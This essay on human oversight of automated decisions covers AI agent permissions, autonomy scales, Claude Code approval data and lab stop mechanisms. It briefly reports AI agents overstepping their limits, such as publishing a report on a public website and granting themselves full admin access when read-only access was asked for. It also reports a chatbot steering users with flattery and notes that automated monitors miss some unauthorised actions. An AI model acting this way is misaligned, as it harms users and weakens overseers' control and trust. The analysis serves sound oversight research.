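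### Would machines err less than frightened soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of the target. It also feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Those who were angry or had lost a comrade were more likely to do so.

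People under stress also misread accurate information from machines. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part.

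One of the Israeli officers made a similar argument, telling the *Guardian* that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he added that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. Taking anger out of the choice of target may also make people less reluctant to kill.

Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey reply that machines lack the understanding of people needed to recognise a fighter who is surrendering or a child carrying a toy gun. That objection may weaken as AI improves. A more lasting objection is that a software fault can repeat across every weapon that uses the software, whereas one soldier's mistake usually affects one attack. Arkin also draws his comparison with soldiers in combat, but the officers who approved Lavender's targets were not under fire. The errors they described came from the number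 of targets, the time allowed and the casualty limits, all of which their commanders had chosen.

Arkin's reasons for expecting restraint from machines also support a more limited role for them, in which software could block a strike but only a person could start one. This would prevent some unlawful strikes, but it would also sometimes stop soldiers from defending themselves, so an army would probably insist on an override.

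## Who decides when an AI agent acts on a person's behalf?

The targeting software in Gaza proposed names, and people planned and carried out the strikes. An AI agent is a model that also carries out the work, taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a payment card or an email account. One instruction can lead to hundreds of actions, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones, so the person who gives the instruction can't know exactly what they are agreeing to.

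### Approving, permitting and stopping

People can keep authority over an agent by approving each action before the agent takes it, by setting permissions in advance (anticipatory control), or by watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary.

Suppose Maya tells an agent to book her a trip to a conference in Lyon and let the organisers know when she will arrive. She could set permissions in advance that allow it to search freely, make refundable bookings of up to €150 and email the organisers, but require it to ask her about anything else.

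| Action | She approves each action | She sets permissions | She watches and can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for trains and hotels | Asks her | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Reserve a refundable room for €130 | Asks her | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, but she can cancel later |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket for €210 | Asks her | Asks her | Goes ahead unless she stops it in time |
| Email the organisers | Asks her | Goes ahead | Goes ahead unless she stops it in time |
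| Email a client to move a call that clashes with the train | Asks her | Asks her | Goes ahead unless she stops it in time |

Approving each action gives Maya the most control in theory, but the request to contact her client arrives among dozens of requests to open web pages. With permissions, she gets only the two questions she is likely to care about. If she relies on stopping the agent, she has to be at her screen when it writes to the client. Being able to stop the agent is most useful for actions she can also undo.

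Maya's permissions have gaps because she writes them before she knows what will come up. The agent could reserve three refundable rooms at €130 each without breaking her rule, unless she also limits the total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* separates an agent's access to data from its right to use a tool and its right to take a particular action. Letting the agent read Maya's email to find the conference dates shouldn't also let it write to her clients.

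She could also approve a plan, such as a short itinerary listing the train, the hotel and the moved call together, while they are still easy to change. But if the train sells out, the agent needs either a new approval or some freedom to change the plan.

### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | How it works | Maya's trip |
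|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the agent's actions | She picks a train and tells the agent to book it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point | She chooses the train while the agent compares hotels |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | It asks whether she would rather leave early or stay an extra night |
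| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails, faces a high risk or needs approval | It asks before buying the non-refundable ticket |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch | She finds out about the moved call from the log |

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how a computer and an operator share a single decision, whereas these levels describe a user's role over a whole task. They don't fully separate who leads from who can prevent an action. If an agent plans the whole trip but needs Maya's approval for every step, it leads as it would at level 4, but she can veto anything it does. Level 4 has the same weakness as the one-click benefits office, since users can disengage and give meaningless approvals. Feng and his co-authors list how to prevent this as an open question.

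The names of the levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas on the scale by Feng and colleagues the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead. A supplier that advertises a "consultant-level" agent could mean either arrangement.

The two groups also disagree about what determines an agent's autonomy. Morris and colleagues link higher levels of autonomy to advances in capability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay version of the 2025 paper, argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. This is true of Maya's agent, since the same model could run under any of her three arrangements. Capability still affects the choice, because a user has little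 reason to approve every search by an agent that rarely gets one wrong.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an agent's authority should match the checks and skills around it, because too much authority creates danger and too little creates needless friction.

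An agent's actual level of autonomy may differ from the advertised one. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's possible impact and the oversight it allows by inspecting the code that runs it, without running the agent. Such an inspection could show that an approval step exists, but not whether anyone reads the requests.

### How often users approve, and what they miss

The most detailed figures on how often users approve an agent's requests come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for writing software. In its original default mode, Claude Code asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, while the earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%.

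As with the veteran benefits officer, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped thinking, because most requests are for harmless commands. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The two rates suggest that users engage more when a request describes the work as a whole, although they don't measure the same kind of judgement, since a user may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

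Anthropic tested users' attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automated check, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

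The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected six that the check had let through. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Users would have to answer every request for that small gain, and Anthropic says there can be hundreds a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes.

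The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose company's customer database was at risk would probably check requests more carefully, so 13.6% may underestimate the rate in real work. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to real users, since they also face long runs of harmless requests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less.

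Its evidence from real use also favors the automated check but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

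Many users had already stopped approving each action. By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Experienced users seem to rely more on watching the agent and stopping it. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News adds that the share exceeds 40% among users with about 750 sessions, who interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The more frequent interruptions suggest that experienced users are paying attention, although they may also be giving the agent harder tasks. Automatic approval may also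 have risen because some people needed time to switch from the default, manual approval, to the setting they preferred, according to the study's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to requesting approval for each action, which is a form of deferral.

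The check also moves some authority from the user to the supplier. Anthropic wrote the more than 20 default rules on what to block, including mass deletions and sending internal data outside the organisation. Users can change many of these rules, but most people will probably keep the defaults. They may still be safer than when they approved 97% of requests. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review where mistakes could damage important infrastructure. In Anthropic's own tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

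### Steering and stopping inside the laboratories

AI companies also use agents to build their own products. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Their involvement doesn't show who has authority over the work. An engineer who rewrites half of an agent's code and one who adds a single line are both involved, while someone who contributed nothing could have the authority to reject the code.

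OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone must first notice the problem and decide to give the order. If an agent acts every five seconds, it could take seven more actions before it stops. A 35-second delay may be short enough to limit the damage from a long training job, but it would be too long to stop Maya's email. OpenAI also stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, which follows Bainbridge's advice to automate any response that people would be too slow to make.

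### The scope of an instruction

Somebody has to work out what an agent's permission covers, regardless of how the agent got it. The law of agency has long dealt with this problem for people who act on behalf of someone else, known as the principal. A human agent has *actual authority* to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said to them or done. This includes minor steps that the principal didn't mention but the task requires.

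*Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe because of something the principal said or did. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director acted as managing director of a property company, although the board had never appointed him to that position. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the board had let him act as managing director.

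An action can serve the principal's goal and still fall outside the agent's authority. A human assistant with Maya's instructions would have actual authority to buy the ticket and probably to pay the hotel's tourist tax. The assistant's authority to move the client's call is more doubtful. Moving it would help Maya catch the train, but she might rather take a later one than inconvenience that client.

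AI agents have gone beyond the permission people gave them. Anthropic describes an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. An employee asked another agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both actions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as wider permission.

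Anthropic's check on agent actions applies a stricter rule than agency law applies to a human assistant. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Even so, in most of the cases the company examined where the check missed a dangerous action, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up" hasn't necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion, and approving one action doesn't mean approving the next similar one.

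Because of apparent authority, Maya's private instructions to the agent may not protect her. If the agent books a €400 room through her account, the hotel receives her name and card details but cannot know about her €150 limit. It can reasonably assume she agreed to the price. A payment card that declines charges above €150 would protect her better than an instruction, because the limit works even if the agent misunderstands her.

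The comparison with human agents is only an analogy. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, recognises that software can make a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. A court might therefore hold Maya to the booking without asking whether her agent had authority.

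Actual authority is harder to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court can question a human assistant about what they believed, but it can't treat a model's later explanation as testimony, so it would probably have to ask what a reasonable person would have understood from Maya's words. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay for losses caused by exceeding their authority. Software has no money to pay with, and the supplier that chose its default behaviour has its own commercial interests.

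When a human assistant wrongly moves a client's call, the mistake usually affects one employer, and a complaint the next morning may prevent a repeat. A model that misreads a common instruction can make the same mistake for thousands of users. Maya can correct her own agent's permissions, but only the supplier can fix the model for everyone.

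## Why require a human decision-maker, and who answers for the result?

Maya may have to pay for a room that her agent should not have booked. Governments often respond to problems like this by requiring a person somewhere in the process. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed giving people the final say over important automated decisions. Such rules rarely explain what purpose the person should serve.

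### Nine roles for a person

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that a lawmaker might want a human decision-maker to fill. The last column of this table applies them to the housing agency.

| Role | What the person is for | What a housing officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing results that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Facts the software lacks, and the power to change the result |
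| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | Practice at deciding claims unaided |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons | Insight into how the software reached its result |
| Dignitary | Treating the person judged with respect | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Answering for the result | Enough control to deserve the blame |
| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the risks | Only to be there |
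| Friction | Slowing the process down | A step that the software can't skip |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a job | A salary |
| Interface | Helping people use the system | Patience and plain language |

A rule that requires only "human review" could lead an agency to appoint the wrong person. An officer who is supposed to catch errors needs the power to change the software's results, while one who explains refusals only needs to understand the software. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to state which role they mean, or to require suppliers to state it. Suppliers who did so convincingly could face lighter scrutiny, and those who refused could face fines.

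Stating the human's role would also expose arguments that are really about protecting jobs. Doctors, lawyers and lorry drivers have an interest in keeping their jobs, and saying that a job prevents errors is an easy way to defend it. Protecting livelihoods is a legitimate aim, but if human drivers cause more accidents than automated lorries would, keeping them puts other road users in more danger. If the concern is errors, requiring better software might prevent more of them than requiring a human.

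Friction is unusual because a person can provide it without exercising any judgement. Some trading firms profit from computers that buy and sell faster than people can react. A rule that made a trader approve each order would remove much of that advantage even if she never rejected one.

Michigan's unemployment agency offers evidence on how well human reviewers correct a system's errors. It used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, send questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked, and then take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit which found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The agency hadn't assigned cases to reviewers at random, so the gap may partly reflect reviewers getting easier cases. Even so, the 44% error rate shows that the process needed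 more than a reviewer at the end. The state settled a lawsuit in 2017 by agreeing to involve a person in every fraud determination.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the department would investigate the discrepancy if she revised it. The claimant would get a ruling with reasons and the referee's name at the bottom. But a referee can hardly weigh a transcript in five minutes, and investigating only the revisions makes signing the easier choice.

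Having a person sign off on a decision may also increase public acceptance less than officials hope. In a survey experiment, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people considered decisions less legitimate as AI's role in them grew, but the source of the data mattered far more. An agency might therefore gain more trust by collecting information specifically for the decision than by having someone sign off on the output of a system that uses data compiled by a third party.

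### The MABA-MABA trap

A lawmaker falls into the MABA-MABA trap, named after the Fitts list, by adding a person to supply the flexibility that software lacks without asking whether the job will let that person use it. A housing officer can be flexible when she interviews a claimant, but not when her job is only to look at a score and click "confirm".

A process that combines officers and software can have the faults of both. It is slow because a person has to act, inconsistent because officers differ, and still rigid because the officers know only what the software shows them.

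Crootof and colleagues suggest that lawmakers in the EU and Colorado may have required people to verify face recognition matches because the software makes more errors for Black women than for white men. Verification helps only if people can spot those errors, but the 801 volunteers who compared photographs missed about a fifth of the most convincing false matches. Before relying on trained staff to correct bias, somebody would have to test whether they do better than the volunteers and whether they do equally well for every group.

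### The case against a human decision

Human judges disagree with each other, and with themselves, far more than most people realise. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that should be identical. They describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same risk. The median difference was 55%, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700.

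Noise matters as much as bias in the standard measure of error:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the correct housing payment for a certain kind of claimant is £500 a month. Officers award £500 on average, with a standard deviation of £100, so their average squared error is 0² + 100² = 10,000. Software awards each of these claimants £460, so its average squared error is 40² + 0² = 1,600. By this measure the software is far better, although it underpays every claimant. A uniform error is also easier to discover and correct than a hundred different ones. But an underpaid claimant might get the right amount from another officer on appeal, while the software would give her £460 again. The agency also saves £40 on each claimant, so it has little reason to look for the fault.

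Sunstein argues that algorithms can also reduce bias. His 2019 essay discusses research on New York bail decisions suggesting that judges give too much weight to the current charge, and so treat some high-risk defendants accused of minor offenses as low-risk. An algorithm trained to predict missed court dates gives the charge only the weight that the data support. Discrimination may also be easier to detect in software, because an investigator can change one input and run the case again. A judge, by contrast, may not know what influenced his decision. One study found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game.

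Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, argues that people hold machines to a higher standard than they apply to each other. Patients prefer a doctor's diagnosis even when they know the computer's is more reliable, and one fatal crash can turn the public against self-driving cars even though human drivers kill people every day. His essay *Our Robophobia* (2020) compares this to parents refusing a measles vaccine because it carries some risk, when they should ask whether refusing it carries more. Woods accepts that badly designed algorithms can worsen discrimination and that some patients benefit from a doctor who treats them with dignity, but his proposed remedies still include banning human involvement in some decisions.

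Lobel (2024) points out in *Automation Rights* that legislators are most eager to require a human decision-maker where the stakes are highest, as in health care and transport, even though there is significant evidence that automation works well there. If a reviewer adds more errors than she removes, she does more harm when the stakes are high.

Woods is right that a list of an algorithm's flaws proves little without a similar list for the people it would replace. His claim that people are generally biased against machines is less well supported. People who reject a good algorithm after seeing it fail may also follow a bad one when they are busy. Algorithms also don't always do better than people. In the Dane County bail trial, replacing the judge with the algorithm's score would have made decisions less accurate.

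The most careful case against a general right to a human decision comes from the American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He considers high-volume decisions for which plenty of past data exist, such as welfare claims and bail, and tests several possible grounds for the right:

- **Accuracy.** Machine-learning tools often make fewer errors than people do on the tasks that both can perform. If their errors fall more heavily on one race, that is a serious problem, but returning to people who make more errors doesn't solve it.
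- **Participation.** American defendants may speak for themselves in court, but most choose a lawyer to do it. Huq infers that the law mainly protects the choice of a representative, not personal involvement for its own sake.
- **Dignity.** A claimant in a crowded benefits system may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who sums her up in minutes and may simply dislike her. Some people would find a machine less humiliating.

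Huq would give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. A score is calibrated if about 30% of the claimants it rates as 30% likely to be ineligible turn out to be ineligible. He also cites Flint, Michigan, where pressure from residents led the city to drop a tool that predicted which water pipes were defective. The city found far fewer defective pipes once people chose where to look.

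### Attention, mercy and persuasion

A calibrated score can still be wrong about a particular person. Of 100 claimants with a 30% risk score, 70 qualify for the benefit, and calibration doesn't help any of them prove it. Huq himself retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing help after an automated background check flagged her in error. She got it corrected because one conscientious employee looked into it. Individual attention helps in this way when the official can find facts that the software lacks. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness, for example, can discount a risk estimate that assumes he would accept a blood transfusion.

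Mercy goes further, because it means treating someone more leniently than the correct result requires. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which the case for replacing flawed human judges overlooks. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a democratic version of this argument in 2019. They hold that whoever judges should be someone who could one day be judged in turn, whether or not this improves the decisions. A model cannot meet this condition because it will never need housing support or stand trial.

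Mercy and noise look the same in a table of decisions. Virginia's judges had a defensible reason to be lenient with young defendants, but some also favoured white defendants over Black ones with the same scores. An agency that wants to allow mercy therefore needs to have officers record their reasons for it and to check who receives it.

The ability to be persuaded seems to be the strongest of the three replies. A claimant may want to argue that the software has a fact wrong or that the rule shouldn't apply to her, and someone who can listen but not change the result can't help her. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. That right doesn't require a person to make the original decision, which fits Huq's suggestion that the real dispute is about when people become involved.

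This reply depends on a contrast between people and software that language models have weakened. Older scoring software couldn't process an explanation about a violent partner who controlled the bank account, but a language model can read one and change its recommendation. It might respond more patiently than an officer who has four minutes for the case. But the model can't be held responsible for the exception it makes, so the case for requiring a person increasingly depends on responsibility.

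### People who only seem to decide

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate the question of whether a person influences a decision from the question of whether one appears to. That gives four possibilities:

| | A person influences the decision | No person does |
|---|---|---|
| A person seems to be involved | "Manifest humanity": a judge hears a case | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk can only repeat what the computer allows |
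| The process seems automatic | "Faux automation": remote workers steer a delivery robot | "Full automation": a lottery |

A clerk with no authority to make exceptions is the human equivalent of a skeuomorph, a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Suppose a driver is registering a car and the clerk refuses to accept proof of insurance on a phone because the rules require paper. The driver argues, because a human face suggests that a good argument might work, but the clerk can only apologise. The driver has wasted an appeal and may never look for someone with the authority to grant it.

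Misconceptions about who decides also distort public debate. Voters who believe that officers decide benefit claims have no reason to debate whether software should. Faux automation creates the opposite problem, because social media users who think that software removed their posts will complain about automation when the fault may lie with the instructions given to thousands of human moderators.

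The appearance of human involvement can be worth keeping even when software has made the decision. Many patients would want a doctor to tell them that they are dying, whatever produced the prognosis. The doctor then fills an interface role and doesn't deceive anyone if she explains where the prognosis came from. The one-click housing officer is harder to place in the table, since she decides some claims herself but follows the software on 85% of them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that human influence and the appearance of it both come in degrees.

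Organisations can benefit from the confusion. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how clean their products are. The phrase fits a remotely controlled vehicle, whose operator sees the result of each command and adjusts the next one. A benefits officer who refuses a claim usually hears nothing more about it, so there is no loop. This objection matters less than the advice that follows from it, to ask what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

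Laws can also reward companies for saying that a human is in the loop. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but it excluded systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this exclusion gave companies a reason to say a person was involved. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The moral crumple zone

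A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the companies behind it. The person is usually the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* had a new navigation system that was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this switched off safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. On 21 August 2017 the crew lost track of which station was steering, and the ship hit another vessel. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with negligent homicide, but he pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody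 responsible for developing or installing the system has faced any known consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version on other destroyers. It later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones.

Chiodo and colleagues warn against making reviewers scapegoats and illustrate how this happens with the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its driver was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, because touching them would have switched off the self-driving mode. The software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for most of that time, because Uber hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about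 as long as a person takes to react.

The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, for about six seconds. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, although it had settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because someone watching the road would have had several seconds to brake. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had no effective way of making sure she did it.

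### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

The prospect of blame can influence a reviewer before anything goes wrong. Legal scholars feared in 2019 that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI, because a doctor who gives standard treatment is usually safer in court than one who tries something unusual. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants. The German participants included doctors because courts there rely heavily on medical experts, not juries, to decide whether treatment was reasonable.

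Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice.

| The doctor's choice | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
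|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable, so the feared penalty for following it didn't appear. German doctors were especially forgiving of a colleague who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice, but the German public gave that colleague almost no credit for following the advice.

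Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so most groups found even the least popular choice fairly reasonable. The participants read one short scenario online, without hearing lawyers or rival experts or discussing the case with other jurors. A trial could magnify the differences or remove them. For instance, a lawyer could tell a jury that the machine had been right and the doctor had ignored it.

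If real cases follow this pattern, the law gives doctors a reason to accept AI advice that matches normal practice, which is useful when the advice is right. But a doctor who notices that the advice is wrong takes a personal risk by correcting it, much like the housing officer who can be penalized only for paying a claimant the software had flagged.

### Moving liability to designers and deployers

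One remedy is to stop holding people responsible for what a machine does while it is in control. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which isn't yet fully in force, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driving seat over how an authorised car drives itself. The company responsible for the system is accountable to a regulator instead. The person becomes responsible again only after the car has signalled them to take over and given them time to do so. An equivalent rule for offices would protect an officer who approved a wrong result unless she had enough time and information to check it.

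Chiodo and colleagues find a trade-off when a person and a machine pass a problem back and forth. Each exchange leaves a record that helps explain the result, but it also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. They look to English asbestos cases for a model of how to divide responsibility. Workers with the cancer mesothelioma often couldn't prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each negligent employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for, so an employer responsible for ten of fifteen years of exposure would owe two-thirds.

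Under that model, if one employer had gone bankrupt, the victim lost that employer's share of the compensation. Parliament corrected this for mesothelioma within months, with a statute that let victims recover everything from any responsible employer, which could then claim contributions from the others. The statutory rule would suit automated decisions better. Years of exposure can be counted, but there is no agreed way to measure how much responsibility for a refusal belongs to the supplier, the agency and the officer. A claimant could sue the agency for the whole loss, and the agency could then seek a contribution from its supplier.

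Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to the institutions that adopt the software. The EU has moved part of the burden to manufacturers. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too difficult to prove. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses, so a claimant who lost housing support because of faulty software couldn't use it to recover the money.

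## Which arrangements give people real authority over the outcome?

Liability gives agencies and suppliers a reason to prevent wrong decisions, but they still have to work out how. The housing agency has to choose what an officer sees and when, what happens if she disagrees with the software, and which outcomes the software can produce without her. Researchers have tested many of these choices, mostly in short experiments, and some popular remedies worked less well than designers hoped.

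### Judging before seeing the output

An officer who records a provisional decision before seeing the software's output has read the file without knowing that output, and the agency learns how often the output changes her mind. Order also affected how people judged products in *First Impressions* (2026). An AI summary swayed their opinions more when they saw it before customers' reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position.

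People are less influenced by software if they make their own judgment before seeing its answer, but it still influences them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In their final answers, they gave a weight of 0.57 to their own first estimate and 0.41 to the AI's. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own.

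People can also become more committed to a provisional decision when the software agrees with it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement. An officer who has written "refuse" may take the software's "deny" as confirmation, even though both rest on the same missing payslip.

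The agency must hide the output everywhere, including in the list of waiting files. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists whose worklist already showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal. Some radiologists read those examinations in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest.

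The main cost is time, since the housing officers need 18 minutes to decide a claim unaided and 12 to review a recommendation.

### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

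*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice. The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait, or ask for the suggestion.

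| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient on those questions | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion with forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, but people working alone still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made participants slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

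Participants rated the forced versions as more complex. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked these versions, and quotes a warning that people tend to abandon demanding tools in routine work, even if the tools improve their decisions. Professionals may tolerate more demanding tools when the stakes are high. Benefit claims are both routine and high-stakes, so it is hard to predict whether officers would keep using such tools.

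Later tests have had mixed results. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery to steer them. Those without protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, and those given an immediate warning followed 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no improvement over the unprotected group. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased advice about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

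A plain warning is easy to add, so an agency might as well try it first. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But officers who see the same warning on every file will probably stop noticing it, just as Claude Code's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after dozens of requests.

### Explanations, probabilities and flags

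An explanation meant to help the officer see where the software went wrong is easy to believe if it is fluent, and may take a lot of work to check. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another experiment, people who could see a model's workings became worse at detecting its errors.

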